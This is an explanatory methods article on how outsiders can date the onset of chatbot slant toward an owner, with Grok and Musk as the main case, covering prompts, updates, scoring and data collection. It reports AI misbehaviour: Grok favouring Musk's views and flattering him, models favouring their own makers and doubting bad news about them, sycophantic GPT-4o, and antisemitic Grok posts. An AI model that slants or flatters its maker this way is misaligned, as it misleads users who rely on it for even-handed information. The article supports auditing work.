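# Dating the onset of chatbot slant against model updates and owners' public statements

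## What dating a chatbot's slant involves

A chatbot's slant is a consistent lean in its answers towards one person, company or political side, relative to a stated baseline. The slant is owner-directed when it favours the owner, the owner's company or the owner's known opinions. Companies change their chatbots often, and sometimes the answers develop such a slant. Journalists and researchers outside the company then try to date its onset, the time at which it first appears in the answers. They can usually narrow the onset only to an interval, which they compare with the dates of the company's updates and with what the owner was saying in public at the time.

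The best documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people use in its own app and on Musk's social network, X. On July 10, 2025, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest current threat to Western civilization. Latin Times (2025) recorded the answer as "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation". Musk replied the same day, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." By the next morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), which summarizes a New York Times analysis of thousands of Grok answers. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes that the new answer matched Musk's own position.

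An outsider can see only two answers with a promise between them, not how often Grok would have named fertility on July 10 if a hundred people had asked. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers a minute apart (sampling noise), and a question about the "biggest threat" has several plausible answers. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His 'Idiotic' New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) noted that xAI had also launched a new model, Grok 4, on the evening of July 9. The article pointed out that Musk had not said which answer he wanted. By its account, he had at various times named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threat, so any of these answers would have looked like the promised fix.

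### The parts that can change separately

Dating a chatbot's slant is difficult partly because Grok and ChatGPT are products with several components. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, distinguishes the trained model from the instructions, classifiers, filters and serving machinery that a developer adds before anyone can use the model.

To change how an existing model answers, a company usually adjusts its weights, the numbers set by training, through more post-training. In this stage, which follows the first large text-prediction stage, the company trains the model on example answers and rewards the ones that score well. This takes a while. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training. Swapping one finished model for another is much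 quicker. OpenAI rolled out its April 2025 update over two days, and took about 24 hours to restore the old version after the new one was found to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. A new model normally leaves a trace in its name, release notes or the press, but the April update was nearly a silent update, meaning one the company does not announce. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, did not proactively announce it, and later conceded that its release notes had contained too little information.

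The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the company places before every conversation. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that a new prompt can change behaviour quickly without a full update. OpenAI used this approach in April, when it edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night and began the rollback only on Monday. The prompt is the most likely place, among the parts a company controls, for a fix "in the morning".

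The public record of a chatbot's prompts can be very good or almost nonexistent. xAI began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, after a change to its bot on X that Neowin (2025) reported as unauthorized. The repository covers the Grok chat assistant and the @grok account that replies to posts. But Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who documents AI systems on his weblog, observed that xAI updated the repository by hand, and that its published history lacks a line the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search off, and omits the others. Most companies publish no prompts. In April 2026 Willison (2026) named Anthropic as the only major laboratory that publishes the prompts of its chat products, which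 overlooks xAI's repository.

Live search, the fetching of current web pages or social media posts while the chatbot composes an answer, can change an answer even when the company has changed nothing. Grok's July 10 answer cited the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report 2025, among other documents. Willison also reported that Grok 4, when users asked it about controversial topics, sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts first. xAI acknowledged the behaviour on July 15 and edited the prompt to stop it. For a few days, then, a new post by Musk could change Grok's answers without any edit by xAI, if a search found the post. It is unclear whether the fertility answer came about this way. Citations and sometimes a visible query in the answer show what the chatbot searched for or found, so an analyst who saves only the answer's text loses some of this evidence.

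Timoneda describes classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model, and filters that change an answer before it reaches the user. Because these components are separate from the model, a company can replace one without retraining, and outsiders may see only a refusal or a missing reply. In July 2025 xAI said that it was "taking action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", a statement that didn't include a mechanism or a start time.

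Routing, the assignment of each request to one of several models, can also complicate dating. From its launch, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models behind an automatic router (Fortune, 2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a note reposted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a router that could switch models mid-chat, message by message, on sensitive or emotional topics. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. An analyst who does not ask may record a change in the chatbot's opinions when only the model answering has changed. Infrastructure bugs can also change a chatbot's answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced weeks of intermittently worse answers from its chatbot Claude to three such bugs. The trouble began in August, and Anthropic published the explanation on September 17.

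### Three dated series

Dating a slant means keeping three series and comparing them. The first is the chatbot's timestamped answers to a fixed set of questions. The second is the updates to the system, whether the company announced them or outsiders found them. The third is the statement log, a timestamped list of the owner's public remarks about the chatbot, coded for topic, direction and any date the owner promised.

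To collect answers, the analyst has to decide which product to question. The consumer app is what the public uses, with the company's prompt, search, filters and router all in place. The API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's program send text to a model by name, which makes it easy to ask the same question thousands of times. It often also lets the analyst choose a pinned snapshot, a version with a fixed name that the provider says will not change, instead of an alias, a name that the provider can point at a newer version. The two products can behave quite differently. Anthropic states that updates to the prompts of its apps do not apply to its API. In the Times analysis, as summarized in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, a business version of Grok that runs without the public prompts gave much more neutral answers to the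 same political questions than the Grok on X. An analyst who had followed only the business version might have found no slant.

If the app's answers change while the same model's answers through the API stay steady, the cause is probably the app's prompt, search, filters or routing rather than the model's weights.

A chatbot's slant can also depend on who seems to be asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking their question. On abortion, Grok 3 moved towards both liberal and conservative users, while the later Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. An average score would have missed this change. Anyone comparing answers over time therefore has to keep the apparent user the same or vary it on purpose.

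For the July 2025 episode the three series look like this, with one much older entry, a remark by Musk that Fortune (2021) reported from a Wall Street Journal event:

| Date | Answers | Updates | Owner's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | | | Falling birth rates are "one of the biggest risks to civilization" |
| July 6 or 7, 2025 | | New prompt lines allow "politically incorrect" claims | |
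| July 9, evening | | Grok 4 launches | |
| July 10 | Biggest threat: polarization and misinformation | | "Idiotic response"; a fix "in the morning" |
| July 11 | Biggest threat: low fertility rates | New prompt lines warn against blind trust in mainstream media | |
| July 15 | | xAI brings back an earlier prompt | |

Musk's opinion about birth rates was more than three years old when Grok's answer came to match it, so the opinion alone cannot explain why the match appeared on July 11 and not in some earlier month. Only the July 10 promise is evidence about the timing. The date of the first prompt change is also uncertain, because The Daily Beast puts it on the Sunday and Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it on the Monday.

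### Five claims of rising strength

Reports about a slanted chatbot tend to run several claims together. It helps to pull them apart, because each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply:

1. The answers changed.
2. They changed between two known dates.
3. A particular part of the system changed.
4. The change matches a statement by the owner.
5. The owner intended it.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so showing that its answers have changed requires asking repeatedly and comparing how often each answer comes up. Two answers can differ by chance alone. A real change can also be mistaken for random variation, as InfoQ (2025) reports happened at first with the Claude bugs, which passed for normal variation in performance.

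To date a change, an analyst needs answers from before and after it, and can narrow the date only to the interval between them. In the fertility episode that interval is about a day, which is unusually short and owes a lot to luck, since a user happened to ask the question and Musk happened to reply. Even a perfect record may not identify a single moment of change. During OpenAI's two-day rollout in April 2025, for example, some users presumably had the new model while others still had the old one.

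Outsiders go wrong most easily when identifying which part of a chatbot changed. When GPT-4o became flattering, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had launched it with a system message that had unintended effects. Outsiders recovered the prompts from before and after the first fix, and Willison, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, took the earlier prompt to be the cause. This was reasonable, since the prompts visibly differed and an insider had blamed the earlier one. But in a fuller account dated May 2, OpenAI mainly blamed training, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Timoneda concludes more generally that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a behaviour.

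The Grok case is no easier. xAI changed the prompt on July 11, but the lines The Decoder quotes do not mention birth rates. A warning against trusting secondary sources could have pushed Grok away from the World Economic Forum's list of risks, and so away from misinformation. That is a guess, and it would not explain why fertility replaced misinformation.

To match a statement, a change should agree with it in topic, direction and time. Here the topic and time fit closely, but the direction fits less closely than it seems to, because Musk had rejected one answer without naming another. Shared wording would be stronger evidence because it is much less likely to occur by chance. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the Times found cases in which Grok appeared to adopt Musk's phrasing shortly after he promised repairs. With live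 search running, however, Grok could pick up that phrasing from Musk's posts without any edit by xAI.

Intent is even harder to establish. In February 2025 users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The changed text was visible, and it strongly favoured Musk, the owner. But Fortune (2025) quoted xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who blamed an employee who had not asked for approval and said that Musk "was not involved at any point". The denial deserves little weight by itself because xAI had a clear motive to make it, but dates alone cannot refute it.

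In the July episode, by contrast, Musk's promise is direct evidence that he wanted the answer changed, but the evidence is weaker on whether Grok's answers really shifted and what shifted them. An owner can also want a change and fail to get it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and still criticizes Musk daily. The Decoder concludes from the neutral business version that the public Grok's slant results from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the view that the prompts, which people at xAI wrote, make the difference. It does not show whether Musk directed that work, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing two days before the fertility episode, found it unclear whether he was driving the changes.

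### Why the answers come first

An analyst should estimate the onset from the answers alone and write the interval down before opening the update record and the statement log. Otherwise the known dates will bias the estimate, because the analysis involves small choices about which questions to keep, how to score a hedged reply and where to divide "before" from "after". Someone who already knows that Musk promised a fix for the morning of July 11 will find it hard not to make those choices in favour of that date.

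The July updates show that a near match is weak evidence under those conditions. If the first prompt change came on July 6, every day from July 4 to July 17 lies within two days of one of the four updates in the table, so an analyst could attribute almost any onset in that fortnight to an update. If the analyst fixes the interval beforehand, the onset can at least fall outside it.

The fertility question cannot pass this test because it became famous through Musk's complaint. Owners complain about answers they find unusually bad, and some of those will be chance outputs that the chatbot would not have repeated the next day, even without a fix. An analyst who wants to know whether Grok moved towards Musk's views that week would do better to treat the famous pair of answers only as a reason to investigate, and to date the change using questions that nobody had complained about.

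## Choosing questions and scores that can show a slant

Musk shares many opinions with the American right. If Grok starts to argue against higher taxes on the wealthy, its answers move towards both Musk and the Republican Party, and nobody can tell from them whether the slant is towards Musk in particular or the right in general. The question set therefore needs questions on which favouring the owner and a general political lean would produce different answers.

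### Matched questions about the owner and his rivals

An analyst can use matched questions to test whether Grok's answers about Musk are slanted. Each week, the analyst asks Grok whether Musk is trustworthy, asks the same about a comparable person, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, and then puts both questions to other companies' chatbots. Grok's answers about Musk are not enough on their own, because he might deserve a kind answer, and a harsher one next month might reflect something he did in between.

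Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, applied this design to AI companies' bad press. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies and used 25 question templates to ask 21 models, three from each company, about them. The templates include a question about how the story reflects on the company's CEO, who is named, as well as questions about whether the author is fair and whether the user should boycott the company, and a request for a summary. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and completeness, without being told which company's model had written it.

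Some models are kinder than others in general, and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper separate these effects from favouritism with a linear model:

score = average + model + story + judge + template + θ·χ + error

Here χ is +½ when the story concerns the company that made the model and −½ when it does not. The company's partiality, θ, is the extra favour its models show it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok's answers average 3.5 on xAI's stories and 3.0 on everyone else's, while rival chatbots' answers average 2.7 and 3.0. Grok's answers are 0.5 higher for xAI, but the rivals' answers suggest that xAI's stories are worse than the rest by 0.3, so Grok's favour is 0.8. The published θ is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean total favour to the maker and total disfavour to everyone else.

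xAI's models had the highest partiality, 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082, Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. Finke and Casper found no partiality for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Versions from one company also differed: Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 and Grok 4.3 scored 0.130, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. So the measure is fine enough to register a difference between releases, which is what dating requires. It does have a weakness, which is that it takes the rivals' treatment of xAI as the standard. If the other companies' models were unfairly harsh on xAI in particular, a perfectly fair Grok would look partial.

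A chatbot can also protect its maker by casting doubt on news stories about it. A keyword search for suggestions that a story was fabricated matched 22 percent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic, but only 9 percent of their answers about other companies. Such doubts are natural when a story broke after the model's training data ended. Finke and Casper adjusted for this and got almost the same results, but anyone comparing versions released months apart should make the same adjustment, because a story missing from one version's training data may be in the next version's.

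A model can also come to favour its maker without anyone planning it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and two names, and asked them to put one of the names after each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Google's Gemini 98 percent of the time. Through the API, the figure was 53 percent, about what chance would produce. It rose to 94 percent when the researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to almost zero when they told it that it was Gemini. A company that adds its product's name to a prompt could therefore cause what looks like the onset of a slant towards the product's owner. An analyst who uses the API has to decide whether to tell the model who made it, and then keep to that decision.

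The same experiments show why a raw comparison of two CEOs misleads. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model gave Altman the favourable pairings 38 percent of the time against Google's Sundar Pichai, which looks like a preference for Pichai. When the prompt identified it as a competing model, Altman's share fell to 9 percent. Lehr and colleagues think Pichai's public standing anchored the answers, but the model's supposed identity still shifted them by 29 percentage points in favour of its own CEO.

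### Where the owner and his allies disagree

Questions about xAI's bad press can't show whether Grok's politics follow Musk's. For that, the useful topics are those on which he departs from his allies. Musk has criticized Donald Trump's tariffs, for example, and has defended visas for skilled foreign workers against objections from many of Trump's supporters. The analyst writes down beforehand which way each explanation predicts that the answers will move:

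| Question | If Grok moves towards Trump's side | If Grok moves towards Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on the wealthy | Against higher taxes | Against higher taxes |
| Tariffs | In favour | Against |
| Bad news about xAI and its rivals | No particular change | Kinder to xAI |

The tax question can show that something changed, but it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The tariff question can do so only while Musk and Trump disagree, so the predicted direction must be based on what Musk was saying at the time.

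Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, ran a related test on people instead of topics. They compared biographies of American politicians in Wikipedia with those in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, and asked whether the differences came from party favouritism, ideology or Musk's politics. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

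Grokipedia exaggerates each politician's position, but comparing party averages can make this look like favouritism towards a party. In February 2026 its biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans, by 0.126 on average, while the average for Democrats barely differed. Koch and Posztos also placed 1,022 of the politicians on a left–right scale based on their votes in Congress. In the November data, the difference between the two encyclopedias was 0.067 plus 0.227 times the politician's score, so Grokipedia leaned further left than Wikipedia for politicians below about −0.3 and further right for those above it. The Democratic average hides this pattern because the differences for liberal and moderate Democrats go in opposite directions.

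Koch and Posztos summarize this as stretching the spectrum "rather than favoring a party". That seems slightly too generous, since the 0.067 remains even for a politician exactly in the middle. Grokipedia both stretches the spectrum and tilts modestly to the right relative to Wikipedia.

To test for the owner's politics, the study looked at 27 Republicans in whose races Musk's political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. Their Grokipedia biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparably contested races without the PAC's money. The difference of 0.016 has a confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072, so the data rule out a large extra rightward lean for Musk's candidates but not a small one. The comparison also doesn't cover policies on which Musk and other Republicans disagree, so Grokipedia could repeat his opinions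 on tariffs and still pass.

### Refusals and averages that hide a change

Opposite movements can also cancel out in an average across topics. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the New York Times analysis of Grok, which found that by July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. The overall score alone would have shown a much smaller change than Grok's users saw.

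Refusals are harder to score. Many studies place them at the midpoint of the scale, which treats declining to answer as a moderate view. Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases shows how much this method can hide. Each scripted user revealed one of five political identities, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations per identity with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. With three answers per conversation, each version gave 150 answers per identity, scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either counts as a refusal.

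| User's views | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: mean score | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When refusals are scored as 5, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72. Both look centrist because most of their scores are fives from refusals, which made up 87 percent of Grok 3's responses and 80 percent of Grok 4.3's. Among the answers that took a position, the averages are about 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3.

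The rows are more informative than either pair of averages. Grok 3 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while Grok 4.3 gave them answers slightly more restrictive than the midpoint. Both versions gave conservative users restrictive answers. The answers to moderate liberals did not change, and those to moderate conservatives became less restrictive.

Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because the two versions answered different users. Grok 3 gave more than three quarters of its positions to liberal users, while Grok 4.3 gave about half of its positions to conservatives. Weighting the four identities that both versions answered equally gives averages of 4.0 for Grok 3 and 3.5 for Grok 4.3. Much of the apparent fall from 5.7 to 3.6 therefore comes from a change in which users Grok answered, not in what it said to a given kind of user.

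The safest practice is to track the share of questions answered separately from the average position for each kind of user, because either can change first. A chatbot that stops answering liberal users in March and starts answering conservatives differently in June has two onsets, and a combined score would misdate both. The follow-up questions also have to stay the same. Grok 3 took a position with at most 4 percent of any group when first asked, and two thirds of the moderately liberal users got one only after pressing a second time, so a test without follow-ups would have recorded almost only refusals.

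Most answers are missing, which limits how far the positions can be trusted. For Grok 4.3, the score rises by 0.73 points with each step from conservative to liberal in the user's identity. Timoneda calculated that this figure could range from −2.27 to 2.56 if the refused answers had all been extreme in one direction or the other. This worst case is very unlikely, but it shows that the evidence covers only the occasions on which Grok answered. The comparison also covers only two releases, so the change may have arrived with any version between them. Timoneda could not rerun Grok 3, which is no longer available.

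### Why the scoring must stay fixed

A series of scores can jump because the chatbot changed or because the scoring did. A change in scoring is a serious risk when another language model is the judge. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate the same encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians for neutrality. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 percent of the articles neutral, and Claude rated 25 percent neutral. An analyst who switched from one to the other partway through a series would see a large change even if the text being scored stayed the same. All four models still rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, so comparisons made with a single judge can hold up even when judges disagree about the level.

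Small choices in the instructions to judge models also affect the scores. In a pilot, Timoneda told two judge models that an answer arguing against the user counted as leaning away from the user's side. The judges applied this rule differently, and their scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.17). After Timoneda rewrote the rule to score only the position the answer took, the correlation rose to 0.73. One-word answers still caused disagreement in the main study. When Grok answered only "Yes" when asked whether people should have free access to guns, GPT-5.5 gave it a 0, the most permissive score, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5. Grok's answers on guns clearly followed the view on abortion that the user had revealed earlier when scored by GPT-5.5, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance when scored by Claude alone.

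The judge should be a pinned snapshot, since an alias could receive a silent update. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and one rubric for both Grok releases, and Koch and Posztos pinned their classifier, so the differences between dates in their results come from the texts. Human coders should work from written rules with examples and receive the answers in random order with the dates hidden. Otherwise, their standards may drift over the same months that the series covers.

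Scoring rules sometimes turn out to be wrong. Finke and Casper noticed that their code had the scale upside down for two of the 25 templates, so they reversed the scores for every answer to those two. If an error like this turns up in a series over time, or the provider withdraws the judge model, the remedy is to rescore everything from the first day. The analyst can do this only if they have kept the full answers as well as the scores.

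### Correction or slant?

Even if the questions are good, the scoring is fixed and Grok's answers clearly move to the right, Musk's supporters can still call the move a correction, and they have some evidence. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of six models on political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Each model had to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3 percent. Grok's shares were 40 and 33 percent, and the remaining 27 percent of its answers gave both sides.

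By this measure even Grok leaned left in June 2026, almost a year after Musk's promised fixes, and a further move to the right would bring it closer to balance. But the lead of seven percentage points is small, equal to about two of the somewhat more than two dozen questions. The 30-word limit also pushes a model to pick a side, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. The Post tested the models through an API with its own system prompt, so the public Grok, which was less neutral than the business version in 2025, may well have been further to the right than in these results.

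Calling a change a "correction" implies a target, even if the starting point was left of centre. Equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments are a poor target for questions that evidence can settle. Timoneda asked the six systems about vaccine safety and scored their answers on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. For users who had revealed no opinion, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 6.98, while the other five systems averaged between 8.44 and 10. For moderately skeptical users, Grok 4.3's answers averaged 3.71. One judge model scored all of these answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but a move away from the scientific consensus does not correct a political bias. A balanced chatbot should also treat users on both sides alike, which Grok 4.3 did not do on abortion.

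Critics who call the move a slant usually compare Grok with its own past or with its rivals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots whose answers to political quizzes changed noticeably, so an industry-wide cause is unlikely. But neither the rivals nor an earlier version of Grok can be assumed to be neutral, and the Post's results suggest that most of the rivals are not.

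Other baselines give different results. Anthropic tests whether a model helps equally well with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same request. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Grok 4 scored 96 percent, slightly above Anthropic's own models and well above GPT-5 at 89 percent. A chatbot can do well on this test and still lean strongly when someone asks for its opinion. There is also no agreement on how to score answers that present both sides. Schaul counts them as balanced, while Timoneda would count many of them as refusals. In the survey of 10,000 Americans behind the Post's questions, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But some scholars quoted by the Post say that a middle position is itself political and tends to benefit the stronger side.

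The analyst can date a slant without settling this dispute, but needs to choose a baseline before looking at the results. Suppose Grok's average score rises from 4 to 5 in July and to 6 in September, on a left–right scale where 5 is the midpoint and higher numbers are further right. The slant begins in July if the baseline is Grok's earlier answers, but in September if the baseline is the midpoint, which would make the July change a correction. A promise the owner made in early July would fit only the July date.

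## Collecting and recovering the chatbot's past answers

To compare Grok's answers over time, an analyst needs old answers, but most people become interested in a slant only after it has appeared. An analyst who starts late can look for answers that someone else collected and saved at the time, or for replies the chatbot posted publicly, as Grok does on X. If neither exists, the analyst can try to recreate the old chatbot by running an old model version with an old system prompt.

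### Answers saved at the time

Saved answers are the best evidence because they come from the real product and the question is known. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) recorded a change in Grok that would have been very hard to find afterwards. They asked chatbots from four companies to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific reliability of a passage arguing that evolution favours peoples who protect their gene pool from migration and mixing. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this claim. They ran the test in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026, through the APIs and by hand on the companies' websites.

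In the first round, which ended on November 3, Grok's ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. In the second round, which began on November 8, they were all between 70 and 75. xAI had announced nothing. Grok's ratings through the API averaged 24.8 in both rounds.

Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump to a silent overnight patch, but they can date it only to the five days between the rounds, and they do not know what xAI changed. On November 7 Musk reposted a claim about new system prompts, which could explain the jump. The website may also have switched models. Later that month a variant called Grok 4 Fast gave the passage exactly 70 in all 20 runs through the API, close to the website's average of 71. But the researchers recorded the website's model as Grok 4 in both rounds, so a switch is only a guess.

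### Grok's public replies

Grok's posts on X are a dated record of its actual answers, including those that used live search. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 threads containing about 1.1 million posts by Grok and its users. The threads run from March to early October 2025, so they cover all of the July updates.

The main difficulty is that the questions vary, because users ask about whatever is in the news. *Asking Grok (2026)* found that they mostly want information or verification. If X users spend a week discussing a riot, more of Grok's replies will be about crime, and its average score can move even if its slant hasn't changed. Migliarini and colleagues also found that Grok sometimes copied the slang and profanity of the person it was answering, so its replies can sound angrier when users are angrier.

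Comparing replies to similar questions before and after an update helps date a change in slant. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes such a pair from July 2025. Before that month's first prompt change, according to NBC News, a Grok reply about Jews in Hollywood criticized "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control. Afterwards, another reply said that Jewish executives "still dominate" the major studios. But the second user had asked a leading question about whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into films, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

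The way researchers collect posts can also create apparent changes. Migliarini and colleagues sampled up to 300 conversations per six-hour period in most months, but only about 150 in July and the first week of August, while they adjusted their software. A simple count of slanted replies would tend to fall by half in the month with the most updates, so analysts should compare the share of replies that are slanted instead. Because the sample starts from Grok's replies, it also misses requests that Grok ignored. *Fact-check? (2026)* started from users' requests for fact-checks in early 2026 and recovered Grok's replies to 75.3 percent of them. Grok may have answered some of the other requests too, so this figure doesn't show how often it stayed silent.

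Deletion does the most damage because it removes the most revealing posts. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this stopped within a few hours and many of the replies were deleted. Several of Grok's antisemitic posts from July have also disappeared. When Migliarini and colleagues screened their collection with an automatic classifier, it flagged only 0.09 percent of Grok's replies as toxic and none as attacks on a group's identity, although the collection covers the week when Grok praised Hitler. The classifier may have missed politely worded bigotry, but the researchers, who call their figure a lower bound, also warn that X may have removed the worst posts before the data was collected.

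The published dataset contains the posts' identification numbers without the text, to respect later deletions. Users have to download the posts again and get only those that still exist. Two people who work from the same list a year apart may therefore get different series, and the later one will probably contain less of the slant.

### Screenshots and viral posts

Once a post is gone, a screenshot is often the only record, and people are more likely to share screenshots of funny or shocking answers than of ordinary ones. *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) gives an example from November 2025. After the novelist Joyce Carol Oates criticized Musk, users started asking Grok to compare him with famous people. Grok rated Musk above Jesus as a role model and predicted that Musk would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. The screenshots led to articles in The Washington Post and The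 Atlantic.

The number of flattering answers people see depends partly on how many people ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok had always picked Musk in one of every 100 such comparisons. With five people asking each day, a flattering answer would appear about once in three weeks and probably go unnoticed. If the joke then spread and 20,000 people asked in a day, there would be about 200 flattering answers, which would look like a sudden onset even though Grok had not changed. Grok may have changed that November, but the screenshots alone can't establish that it did.

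When the slant is real, the first viral answer still comes later than the first slanted one. If users ask *n* relevant questions a day, a share *p* of the answers is slanted, and each slanted answer has a chance *q* of attracting attention, then the average wait before anyone notices is about

1 / (*n* · *p* · *q*) days.

If users ask a chatbot 50 questions a day, a tenth of the answers are slanted, and one in 50 of those is noticed, it takes ten days on average for someone to notice a slanted answer. xAI made four updates in about ten days in July 2025, so a delay that long could lead a researcher to attribute a slant to the wrong update. A viral post gives the latest possible date for an onset, provided the post's date is genuine and the answer reflects a change at all.

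A single screenshot is also weak evidence of what the chatbot usually answers. In late October 2025, one person could have posted a genuine screenshot from Grok's website in which Grok rejected the gene-pool passage with a score of 10, and another person a genuine screenshot in which it endorsed the same passage with a 92. Screenshots also often leave out the earlier conversation. Musk claimed that users had tricked Grok into flattering him, which a cropped image cannot refute, though a link to the whole conversation might.

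### The New York Times reconstruction

For a September 2025 analysis, reporters at The New York Times recreated Grok's old answers instead of searching for them. According to The Decoder, they used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and sent each set of questions with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. They could do this because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts that May. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta suspected that this practice might be "transparency theater that ends quickly".

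eWeek puts the number of answers in the thousands. One answer to each question under five prompts would give only 205, so the reporters must have repeated the questions many times or tested many more prompts. The published accounts of the analysis describe these stages:

| Prompt | Main change | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point | Grok declines to say whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 |
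| July 6 | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | Grok associates the left with more violence |
| After the antisemitic posts | xAI temporarily withdraws the permission | A marked move to the left |
| July 11 | A warning against blind trust in mainstream media | More than half of the answers have moved right, about a third left |

The comparison continued to July 15, when xAI restored an earlier prompt. The leftward move in the third row, reported by heise online, lasted only days, and someone collecting answers weekly could easily have missed it. The violence question deserves less weight than the 41 questions together, because Musk had complained about Grok's answer to it in June. Reports also differ on the social questions. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on them, while the Times passage quoted by FlowingData describes answers that had *moved* left. These are different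 findings, and the quoted passage is the better evidence.

This design is strong because it is an experiment. The reporters could put the same question to the same model on the same day and change only the prompt, so news events could not explain a difference in the answers. *Don't Change My View (2025)* tested a method for detecting ideological bias in a similar way, by comparing Grok 4's published prompt with a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggested that the method also works with long, realistic prompts.

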